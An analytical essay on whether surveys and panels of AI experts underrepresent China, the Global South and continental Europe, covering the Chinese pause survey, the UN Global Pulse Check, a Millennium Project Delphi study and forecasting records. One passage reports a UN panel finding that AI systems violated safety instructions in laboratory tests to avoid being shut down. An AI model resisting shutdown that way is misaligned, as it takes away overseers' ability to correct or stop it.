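In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within days, Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a partner institute asked people in China about the proposal. About 33% supported a pause on either those systems or all large models, 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would not work.

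Opposition was higher among people who worked on large models, at 46%. But 81% of them wanted to make a framework for ethics, safety and governance mandatory for every large model used in services to society, compared with 93% of other AI researchers. The 46% and 81% would match 32 and 57 people out of 70. If the group was that size, the 46% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The team doesn't explain how it found its respondents, so the actual error could be larger.

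Opposition to a pause is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. Some opponents said that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but others said that stopping is impossible or that a six-month pause would change nothing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could oppose a pause for either of the last two reasons.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through each university's Treehole, an online forum open only to current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan.

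| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
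| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

The article's summary gives 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation, evidently because 85.31 and 60.7 lost the digits before their decimal points. Corvino and Li interpret the 61% who disagreed with the third statement as believing that safety requires cooperation, but students who think AI will be unsafe even with cooperation would have disagreed too.

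These students are not an expert panel, because any current student could answer, and a first-year law student counted as much as someone finishing a doctorate in machine learning. Corvino and Li chose them because many may become influential, but that doesn't make them informed about AI risk now. Their views on AI's benefits and harms resemble those of the Chinese public. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, and Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a figure of more than 85% from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

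Students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. A ranking gives only the order of the threats, as two invented students show:

| Chance of causing extinction | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 12% | 0.02% |
| Climate change | 9% | 0.01% |
| Pandemic | 8% | 0.01% |
| Natural disaster | 7% | 0.01% |
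| Misaligned AI | 5% | 0.05% |

Student A thinks extinction from AI is a hundred times as likely as Student B does, even though A ranks AI last and B ranks it first. American adults also put AI last in a similar survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, so that ranking isn't unique to China. The ranking also depends on which risks are listed. When Corvino and Li asked which risks from AI were the most concerning, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

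The 17% of students who thought AI could threaten the human race are harder to reconcile with the 68% in Zeng and Sun's survey. Part of the gap may arise because Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, while only half of the students expected AI to surpass humans at all. But even if all of the 17% came from that half, they would make up only 35% of it. The rest of the gap could come from differences in wording or recruitment, or from the three years between the surveys. Because the results are so far apart, neither percentage can represent Chinese opinion in general, let alone expert opinion.

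### Statements signed by Chinese scientists

Several prominent Chinese scientists have publicly endorsed stronger claims about the danger of AI than any the surveys tested. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) carries a statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists. The organisers released it on 31 October 2023, the day before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The English text says that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese text says that it will.

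Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zeng. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's government separately signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, but a diplomatic text isn't evidence of what researchers think.

Further dialogues followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The 2024 Beijing statement proposed red lines that AI must not cross, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The London declaration is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse. It also mentions losing control of autonomous systems among the wider challenges, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao signed in London, as he had at the first three *International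 Dialogues on AI Safety*, so successive statements partly repeat the views of the same people.

Signatures can't show how common a view is, because nobody counts the people who would have refused to sign. Suppose China has 20,000 AI researchers (an invented figure). If only 1% of them agreed with the 2023 statement, that would still be 200 people, far more than the four who signed. Organisers inviting a few senior scientists to a country house near Oxford could have collected the same four signatures whether 1% or 60% of China's AI researchers agreed. Signatures also don't show how likely the signatories think the risk is, since someone who signs a sentence saying that AI "may" pose an existential risk could put the chance at 1% or at 50%.

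There are few public statements for sceptics to sign. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complains that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. His complaint is about hype and doesn't show how likely he thinks an eventual catastrophe is.

The signatures show that some well-connected people in China take extreme risks seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and names Yao among the key figures in the country's AI safety institute. But the statements and the surveys are not independent evidence, because some of the same people were involved in both. Zeng, who led two of the surveys, also signed the pause letter and another statement on extinction risk, according to *Promising Signals on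 AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI helped plan the 2021 survey and find its participants, and later signed the pause letter too. Surveys that spread through these scientists' contacts may have reached an unusually worried group.

### Could political pressure change the answers?

Respondents who want to sound politically loyal could exaggerate either confidence or concern about AI. China's leaders treat AI as essential to economic modernisation, so a researcher might hesitate to say that it could end in disaster. But the leadership has also called for AI safety oversight, and state media publish warnings. In the China Daily interview *Superintelligence development* (2026), for example, Zeng argues for putting safety first.

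Public statements are especially hard to interpret. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, argues that experts avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines but can speak quite freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. Many of the warnings it collects come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are probably not meant mainly to reassure foreigners, though some scientists may speak up partly to appear far-sighted.

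Corvino and Li consider their questions on regulation and US-China cooperation the most politically sensitive, and the students' answers to both matched the government's preferences. That is weak evidence of self-censorship, since between 55% and 82% of Americans also supported regulation in the polls Corvino and Li cite. The answers about surveillance are better evidence of how freely the students responded. Although the subject is awkward for the Chinese government, 27% of students made surveillance or loss of privacy their first choice among AI risks, more than chose any other. Some students were therefore willing to raise it, though fear may have kept others from doing so.

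The published results were anonymous, but the students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. A future survey could measure how much this affects answers by asking a random half of respondents for an ID and paying everyone with a voucher code that requires no account. If the two halves answered differently, being identifiable would be the likely reason.

A list experiment offers more protection because nobody directly states a view on the sensitive question. A random half of respondents sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other half does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% agree when asked directly, people are probably understating their concern because of pressure,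 and if 40% agree, they are probably overstating it for the same reason. Repeating the experiment with thresholds of 1% and 20% would begin to show how people's probability estimates are distributed.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 500 people in each half has a margin of error of about 12 points. With the 298 AI specialists in the 2021 survey, the margin would be about 23 points, too wide to detect either effect in the example. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their answer to the sensitive one. None of the three surveys included a list experiment.

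### What is known about Chinese experts' catastrophe probabilities

The 2021 survey comes closest to providing a probability, but converting its result into one requires knowing what respondents meant by "yes". Suppose they said strong AI poses an existential risk whenever they thought the chance exceeded some threshold. Since 68% said yes, the median estimate must be above that threshold. If the threshold was 0.1%, the median could be 0.5%, but if it was 10%, the median must be above 10%. Thresholds probably also varied between respondents. The question was about strong AI, so the chance that nobody ever builds it would lower the overall probability.

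In a more recent survey, from 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, including at least 300 working in China, what one thing most worried them about AI. Across all countries, only 3% named existential risk. If researchers in China answered like the rest, that would be about nine people. A breakdown by country would show whether their priorities differ, but not how likely they think extinction is, because someone whose main worry is unemployment might still put the chance at 10%.

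The published evidence is therefore compatible with a median of 1% or 20% among AI experts in China. A median of practically zero is harder to reconcile with the 2021 answers, unless the people who chose to respond were much more worried than their colleagues.

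## What do experts from continental Europe, the Global South and other thinly sampled places say?

In a United Nations survey from May 2024, experts from outside the West were on average more worried than Western experts about most harms from AI, including systems that act in ways nobody intended. But the survey asked about concern over the next 18 months, not the probability of a catastrophe, so it can't provide the probability estimates that are missing for these experts, as they are for China.

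### The Global Pulse Check

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries should govern AI together. At the body's request, the office of his technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024. An annex to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports the answers of 348 people from 68 countries.

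The organisers invited people from their own networks and the advisory body's, including those who had joined its consultations on subjects such as agriculture, children and peace. While the survey was running, they asked respondents for referrals and contacted regional networks to add more experts, especially from regions that such discussions often leave out. This can reach people who never publish at NeurIPS. But the organisers had no fixed list of invitees, and the annex doesn't give the response rate or the questionnaire's languages.

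The annex counts people by nationality and by residence, which few of the surveys of AI researchers do:

| UN regional group | By nationality | By residence |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 175 (50%) | 198 (57%) |
| Africa | 67 (19%) | 58 (17%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 (18%) | 54 (16%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 (9%) | 28 (8%) |
| Eastern Europe | 13 (4%) | 10 (3%) |

The "others" in the first group, called the Western group below, are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Of the 173 people with nationalities outside the Western group, 38 lived in a Western-group country. All the regional results group people by nationality. Americans and Britons made up about a quarter of the sample.

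About three-quarters of respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI or other technology, and only 127 (36%) in training or developing AI, so most were unlike the people who answer the AI Impacts surveys. The mix of expertise was similar inside and outside the Western group, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between the two groups.

The organisers asked whether AI progress and adoption would speed up, and how worried people were overall. They also listed 14 harms and asked how concerned people were that each would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months. The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Respondents could add comments about emerging trends and the people most at risk.

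### Which harms caused most concern

Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Africans had the highest average, at 4.26, followed by Latin Americans (4.07), Eastern Europeans (4.00), the Western group (3.93) and people from the Asia-Pacific (3.79). Their ratings of particular harms varied more. These are nine of the 14:

| Average concern | Western | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Latin America and Caribbean | Eastern Europe |
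|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.85 |
| States using AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.45 | 3.93 | 4.43 | 3.69 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 4.06 | 4.29 | 4.02 | 4.20 | 3.85 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.00 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 4.20 | 3.85 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 4.24 | 3.74 | 4.17 | 3.38 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 3.53 | 4.03 | 3.87 | 3.71 | 3.54 |
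| Harms to labour | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.37 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.31 | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.85 |

Experts from Africa and Latin America worried most about states using AI in war, while those from the Western group and the Asia-Pacific worried most about damage to information integrity.

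The largest difference between the Western group and everyone else, 0.35 points, concerned inaccurate information in critical fields. One plausible reason is that AI makes worse mistakes in many languages spoken outside the West. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

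Concern about inequality was high everywhere, and other surveys suggest why. In August 2024 the same UN office asked 121 experts how much AI would contribute to various goals within three years, on a scale from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative). For economic activity, the average was 2.96 in richer countries and 2.40 in poorer ones. Only experts who said they knew poorer countries well answered the questions about them. In Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 64% of 350 foreign policy experts said the Global South would benefit meaningfully only if developers built AI in a fundamentally different way that used fewer resources. Brandt and Segal, who work at an American think tank, don't say there how many of the 350 came from the Global South.

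Concern differed more by gender than by region in the Pulse Check. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and the largest gap was 0.63 points, for human rights violations. Men made up 55% of respondents both inside and outside the Western group, so gender doesn't explain the regional differences.

### Are the groups large enough to compare?

The annex's charts show averages without margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. The answers on overall concern imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If ratings of individual harms varied by the same amount, chance alone could easily produce differences of this size:

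| Compared with the 175 Western respondents | Respondents | Difference that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 173 | 0.23 |
| Africa | 67 | 0.31 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 0.32 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 0.43 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 0.62 |

Three of the 14 differences between the Western group and everyone else are larger than 0.23: inaccurate information, unintended autonomous actions (0.34) and companies using AI in ways that harm customers (0.29). About one of the 14 would be that large by chance, so at least some of the three are probably real. The result for autonomous actions looks fairly reliable because the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American averages are all between 3.31 and 3.33.

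The Eastern European group has only 13 people, too few to support conclusions about the region. The Latin American group is also too small for most comparisons. Latin Americans rated harms to labour 0.60 points higher than the Western group did, which is hard to dismiss as chance, but most of the other differences between the two groups could be chance.

These margins also assume random sampling, and people whom the UN reaches through its networks may be unusually worried about AI for their region.

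Countries are even harder to compare than regions. The survey had 16 respondents from India, 14 from China, 13 from Germany and 11 from South Africa. Respondents from India and China made up almost half of the Asia-Pacific group, leaving 33 people for all its other countries, including Japan and South Korea. The charts don't show their answers separately.

Continental Europeans are also grouped with other Westerners. Without Americans, Britons and Canadians, the Western group has 72 people, some of them Australians, Israelis or Turks. If continental western Europeans were much more or less worried than Americans, the Western average would not show it. The AI Impacts surveys are more informative on extinction, where Europeans and North Americans gave the same median.

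### The Millennium Project's Delphi study

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, ran a Delphi study on how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study defined AGI as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve new problems at least as well as humans do.

According to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), the first phase gathered the views of 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Russia. The team used these views to write the questions for a larger international panel. Respondents in Quito and Nairobi could comment and propose alternatives, but they were rating ideas the team had developed from the views of experts elsewhere.

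The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on the second phase, which ran online from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The project's national branches, called nodes, helped recruit the panel. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and they could return as often as they liked to read comments and edit their own. The report says that 229 people answered at least one question, but also that 113 of the 338 gave no answers, which would leave 225.

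Europe supplied 39% of participants, North America 22%, Latin America 19%, Asia 17% and Africa 3%. The exact percentages fit a total of 306 people, so they probably cover everyone who signed in, including some who never answered. On that total, about 57 participants were Latin American, nearly twice as many as in the Pulse Check, but only nine were African. The participant list names twelve people in Sofia, seven in Germany and France combined, and four in all of Africa. Recruiting through local branches seems to bring in more participants from countries with an active branch.

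Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI. The most popular of the first group was the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, which 70% rated 9 or 10 out of 10. They disagreed more about institutions:

| Proposed model | Rated effective or very effective |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, aided by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some functions with other UN bodies | 47% |
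| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% |

These percentages combine all regions, so they don't show whether Latin Americans preferred different institutions from Europeans. The team also didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe. One participant in Sofia, the philosopher Boris Grozdanoff, volunteered an estimate of a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, but one person's estimate doesn't show what others in Bulgaria expect.

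### Panels chosen for geographic breadth

Three international bodies deliberately include experts from many countries:

| Body | Members | How they were chosen | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2023–24 | 39 people from 33 countries | By the Secretary-General, from over 2,000 nominations | Recommendations on governing AI |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 people from 37 countries | By the General Assembly, from over 2,600 candidates | Regular scientific assessments |
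| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Nominees of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | One nominee each | Advice to the report's chair |

The figures for the advisory body come from the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres gives the number of candidates for the scientific panel in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. *Governing AI for Humanity* had recommended creating such a panel.

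Selecting panel members from a wide range of countries favours continental Europeans and produces a different mix from matching the world's population. Eight of the scientific panel's 40 members come from African countries, which is about Africa's share of the population. But India has one member and China two, far below their shares. Ten members come from European Union countries, five times the EU's share.

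Several members work outside the countries they represent. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the Senegalese member works at Princeton, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, the Egyptian at ETH Zürich and the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada. The member from Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, though he also co-founded an AI centre at home. Only two members represent the United States on the list, but eight hold posts at American universities. The list of countries is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers working in Senegal or Iran think.

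The panel's first report, from July 2026, shows which risks such a group can agree to raise. It notes that AI works poorly in most of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and warns that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse, such as scams in East Africa that combine mobile money with local languages. The report also warns that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

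It also criticises the evidence available to the panel. Economic research on AI concentrates on the United States, Europe, English-language uses and formal jobs, so it may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The panel's diverse members could point out the missing evidence but couldn't supply it, and when the panel needed an expert forecast of productivity, it used one about the United States from an outside elicitation.

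Without a comparison panel, it is hard to tell how much the members' origins shaped this agenda. Forty experts from California might also have written about neglected languages. But the report at least shows that a group from 37 countries addressed unequal access without leaving out loss of control.

A consensus report, like the statements that Chinese scientists signed, can't show how likely its authors think a catastrophe is. The panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail, and warns only that gaps in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel could learn more by privately asking its members for probabilities and publishing the spread. Even then, eight Africans would be too few to represent African experts.

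The nominated panel of the International AI Safety Report is less involved in writing the text. A British government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, describes the panel as an advisory body that will also promote the findings in members' own countries. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to that edition and had full discretion over its content. The nominees' countries therefore don't show where the report's judgments came from. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN scientific panel, so agreement between the two is not entirely independent confirmation.

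### Present harms and extreme risks

People often claim that experts in the Global South care more about present harms, such as discrimination, than about extreme risks, such as losing control of AI. The Pulse Check partly tests this claim. Its list of 14 harms does not mention extinction, and the items closest to loss of control are unintended autonomous actions and unintended interactions among AI systems.

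Respondents in the Global South did rate most other harms higher than these two. But so did Western respondents, who gave autonomous actions the lowest rating of all 14. The claim is interesting only if the preference for other harms is stronger in the Global South. Since some groups gave higher ratings across the board, it helps to compare each group's ratings of these two harms with its own average for the other twelve:

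| | Western | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Latin America and Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other twelve harms | 3.76 | 4.06 | 3.73 | 3.96 |
| How much lower: autonomous actions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| How much lower: interactions among AI systems | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The preference for other harms over autonomous actions is weaker in all three non-Western groups than in the Western group, which contradicts the claim. But the preference for other harms over interactions among AI systems is stronger among Africans and Latin Americans. They may be less concerned about AI systems acting together, or the phrase "multi-agent interactions" may have meant little to people outside technical research. The two results almost exactly cancel out across everyone outside the Western group, where the two harms average 0.76 points below the other twelve, the same gap as in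 the Western group.

The result also depends on which harms count as extreme. African respondents rated states' use of AI in armed conflict 0.42 points higher than Western respondents did. A war fought with AI could kill far more people than a biased hiring system could, and malicious use by non-state actors could include a biological attack. If these count as extreme risks, African respondents worry about extreme risks more than Western respondents do.

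Critics of the claim reply that the contrast comes from the questions asked. Surveys that include many people from the Global South tend to cover discrimination, jobs and inequality, while AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers about extinction. Someone who compares the results may mistake a difference in questions for a difference between regions. The results looked different in the Millennium Project's study, where every item concerned AGI and people from 65 countries gave their highest scores to an off switch.

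The menu and the 18-month time limit could explain why concern about autonomous actions was so low in the Pulse Check. Few people expect to lose control of AI within 18 months, so someone who puts the chance of this by 2100 at 20% could still answer "slightly concerned". But every region received the same menu and time limit, so these alone can't explain the differences between regions. Fixed menus also don't explain all the attention to other harms, since only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' mostly Western sample named existential risk as their main worry.

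Some experts from these regions take extreme risks seriously. UN News' *The science is here* reports that Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high". The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists an eight-person expert panel on AGI with members from Brazil, Costa Rica, Bulgaria and South Korea. As with the Chinese signatories, these examples don't show how common such views are in their home countries.

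A better test would ask people to rate human extinction alongside discrimination, with half of them randomly assigned a time limit of 18 months and the other half a limit of 2100. If Africans and Europeans differed in the same way on both versions, the time limit could not be the cause. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points on each version would take about 420 people from each region, more than six times as many Africans as the Pulse Check reached.

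## Does the gap distort answers about governance and an AI race?

The gap in representation can clearly distort answers about whom to trust with AI. In a 2019 survey, researchers with first degrees from China trusted the Chinese government far more than researchers from anywhere else did, so the number of Chinese respondents affects the average. The gap could plausibly also distort forecasts about competition between the United States and China, in either direction, but nobody seems to have measured this.

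Where panelists come from affects their answers about governance more than their answers to technical questions. A researcher in Beijing and one in Boston read the same papers about language models, but each probably knows one government much better than the other and lives in a country that stands to gain or lose from an AI race.

Experts from different regions may also disagree about what good governance is. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report another part of the 2019 survey, in which researchers rated the importance of managing 13 issues from 0 to 3. Researchers with first degrees from China rated preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy at 2.10 on average, compared with 2.81 for those with first degrees from Europe. People with such different priorities could agree on the facts about a regulator but disagree about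 whether it was doing a good job.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and value judgments

The effect of a missing country depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What goes wrong if a country is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that will resolve | Will a Chinese model rank in the top three by a given date? | The panel may lack facts | A few well-informed members, and scoring |
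| Conditional forecast | If the United States paused, would Chinese developers slow down? | The panel may misjudge a rival and never find out | Experts on each government who explain their reasoning |
| Value judgment | Which governments do you trust with advanced AI? | The average omits people whose values it should include | Shares that match the target population |

*AI and the Next Global Order*, a questionnaire from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, mixes forecasts for 2035 with conditional questions and rankings of governance outcomes. Its respondents were the 350 foreign policy experts mentioned earlier. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI capabilities, and 43% thought a binding treaty would. If neither happens by 2035,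 nobody will be able to score those answers.

### Forecasts that will resolve

In November 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) reported a crowd forecast of 24% that a Chinese organisation's language model would rank in the top three within 12 months on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. One forecaster gave 4%. Three months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to a Stanford University report quoted by Futurism. The answer was therefore probably yes, depending on how the organisers treated ties.

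The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the answer was yes, the crowd scored (1 − 0.24)² = 0.58 and the individual 0.92, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But events with a 24% chance happen about a quarter of the time, so one surprise doesn't show that the crowd knew too little about China. Showing that would take many questions and a record of where the forecasters came from.

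A slightly different question has had the opposite result so far. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard, now called LMArena. By mid-2026 Chinese models had reached the top five there, but none had taken and held first place. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points on LMArena and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7%. Poor knowledge of a country doesn't always produce a wrong forecast, since someone in late 2024 who still pictured Chinese AI as it was in 2023 would have been wrong about the top three but right, so far, about first place.

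The Forecasting Research Institute put two questions about governments to LEAP in May and June 2026. The first, mentioned earlier, was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models from the American company Anthropic. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

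LEAP is well placed to answer this question because it has many experts on Western governments. Its organisers name ten of the most represented organisations among its 119 policy experts. Nine are American, and the tenth, GovAI, is British. But the question doesn't cover China's government, so the result doesn't show how well the same people would forecast Chinese regulation.

The other question was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected about two, the same as now (China and Russia). The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight, which include India and Japan, would become authoritarian too. The organisers will settle the question using a democracy index from the London-based research company Economist Intelligence Unit. This will give a clear result, but it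 involves a value judgment, since an expert in Beijing might reject the index's definition of democracy.

LEAP also ran an earlier round on security and geopolitics. Because the team records each member's continent, it could compare accuracy by continent as those forecasts resolve. That would test whether Asian members are better at forecasting Asian events, though the team couldn't distinguish experts in China from those in Japan by continent alone.

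### Do local experts forecast their own country better?

Local experts read official documents in the original language and know which officials matter. But they may share their country's blind spots or be reluctant to predict that its policies will fail. No study seems to have compared local and foreign forecasters on AI policy.

The closest evidence concerns specialist knowledge in general. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The comparison doesn't show whether being a citizen of the country helps, because a specialist on Pakistan's nuclear programme could be Pakistani or American.

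A direct test would be to recruit forecasters in the United States and China and ask each of them about both governments. If each group were more accurate about its own government, that would suggest local knowledge outweighs national bias, and if each were less accurate, that would suggest the opposite. If one group were more accurate about both governments, its members might simply be better forecasters.

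The questions would need to be specific enough to score within a year or two. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, describes Foretell, a pilot project that broke broad expert predictions into specific, near-term questions for a crowd to forecast. "Is China racing to build AGI?" might become "Will China's next five-year plan name AGI as a goal?" and "Will a state-owned company open a data centre above a certain size by 2028?"

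Surveying people from many countries is no substitute for this test. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed strategists and forecasters from the Washington think tank's network. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports that about 450 people from 72 countries took part, and that most expected China to overtake the United States economically by 2036. People in the think tank's network may have more in common with one another than with other experts in their own countries. But their answers show that an American organisation's contacts don't necessarily expect the United States to stay ahead.

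### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. Respondents rated how far they trusted each one to act in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). These are the averages by where people took their first degree. The last two columns show people from the United States and China separately, although the regional columns also include them:

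| Average trust, 0 to 3 | Europe | North America | Asia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| Government where they do research | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| US military | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Military where they do research | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
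| United Nations | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| European Union | 1.96 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| Intergovernmental research body | 2.22 | 2.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| Scientific associations | 2.23 | 1.93 | 2.23 | 1.92 | 2.21 |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society) | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.83 | 2.13 | 1.80 |
| Google | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
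| Apple | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Microsoft | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Amazon | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| DeepMind | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Tencent | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Baidu | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

Each respondent rated only five organisations, so each average comes from between 6 and 46 people, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The difference in ratings of the Chinese government is too large to be explained by chance, even though only 14 people from China and 27 from the United States rated it.

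The Asian average is misleading because people who studied in China raised it. Of the 37 people from Asia who rated the Chinese government, 14 had studied in China, and their average was 1.30. The average for the other 23 is (37 × 0.61 − 14 × 1.30) ÷ 23, or about 0.19, close to the North American figure. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for Alibaba. The disagreement is therefore between people who studied in China and everyone else, so adding Indian or Japanese researchers to an American panel would not have represented the Chinese view.

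Loyalty to China can't be the whole explanation. People from China also trusted Western companies (1.56 on average) more than Chinese ones (1.29), and more than people from the United States did (1.16). They may have been more trusting in general, or more inclined to choose high numbers, but neither tendency explains why they rated the US government about the same as Americans did and the Chinese government more than a point higher.

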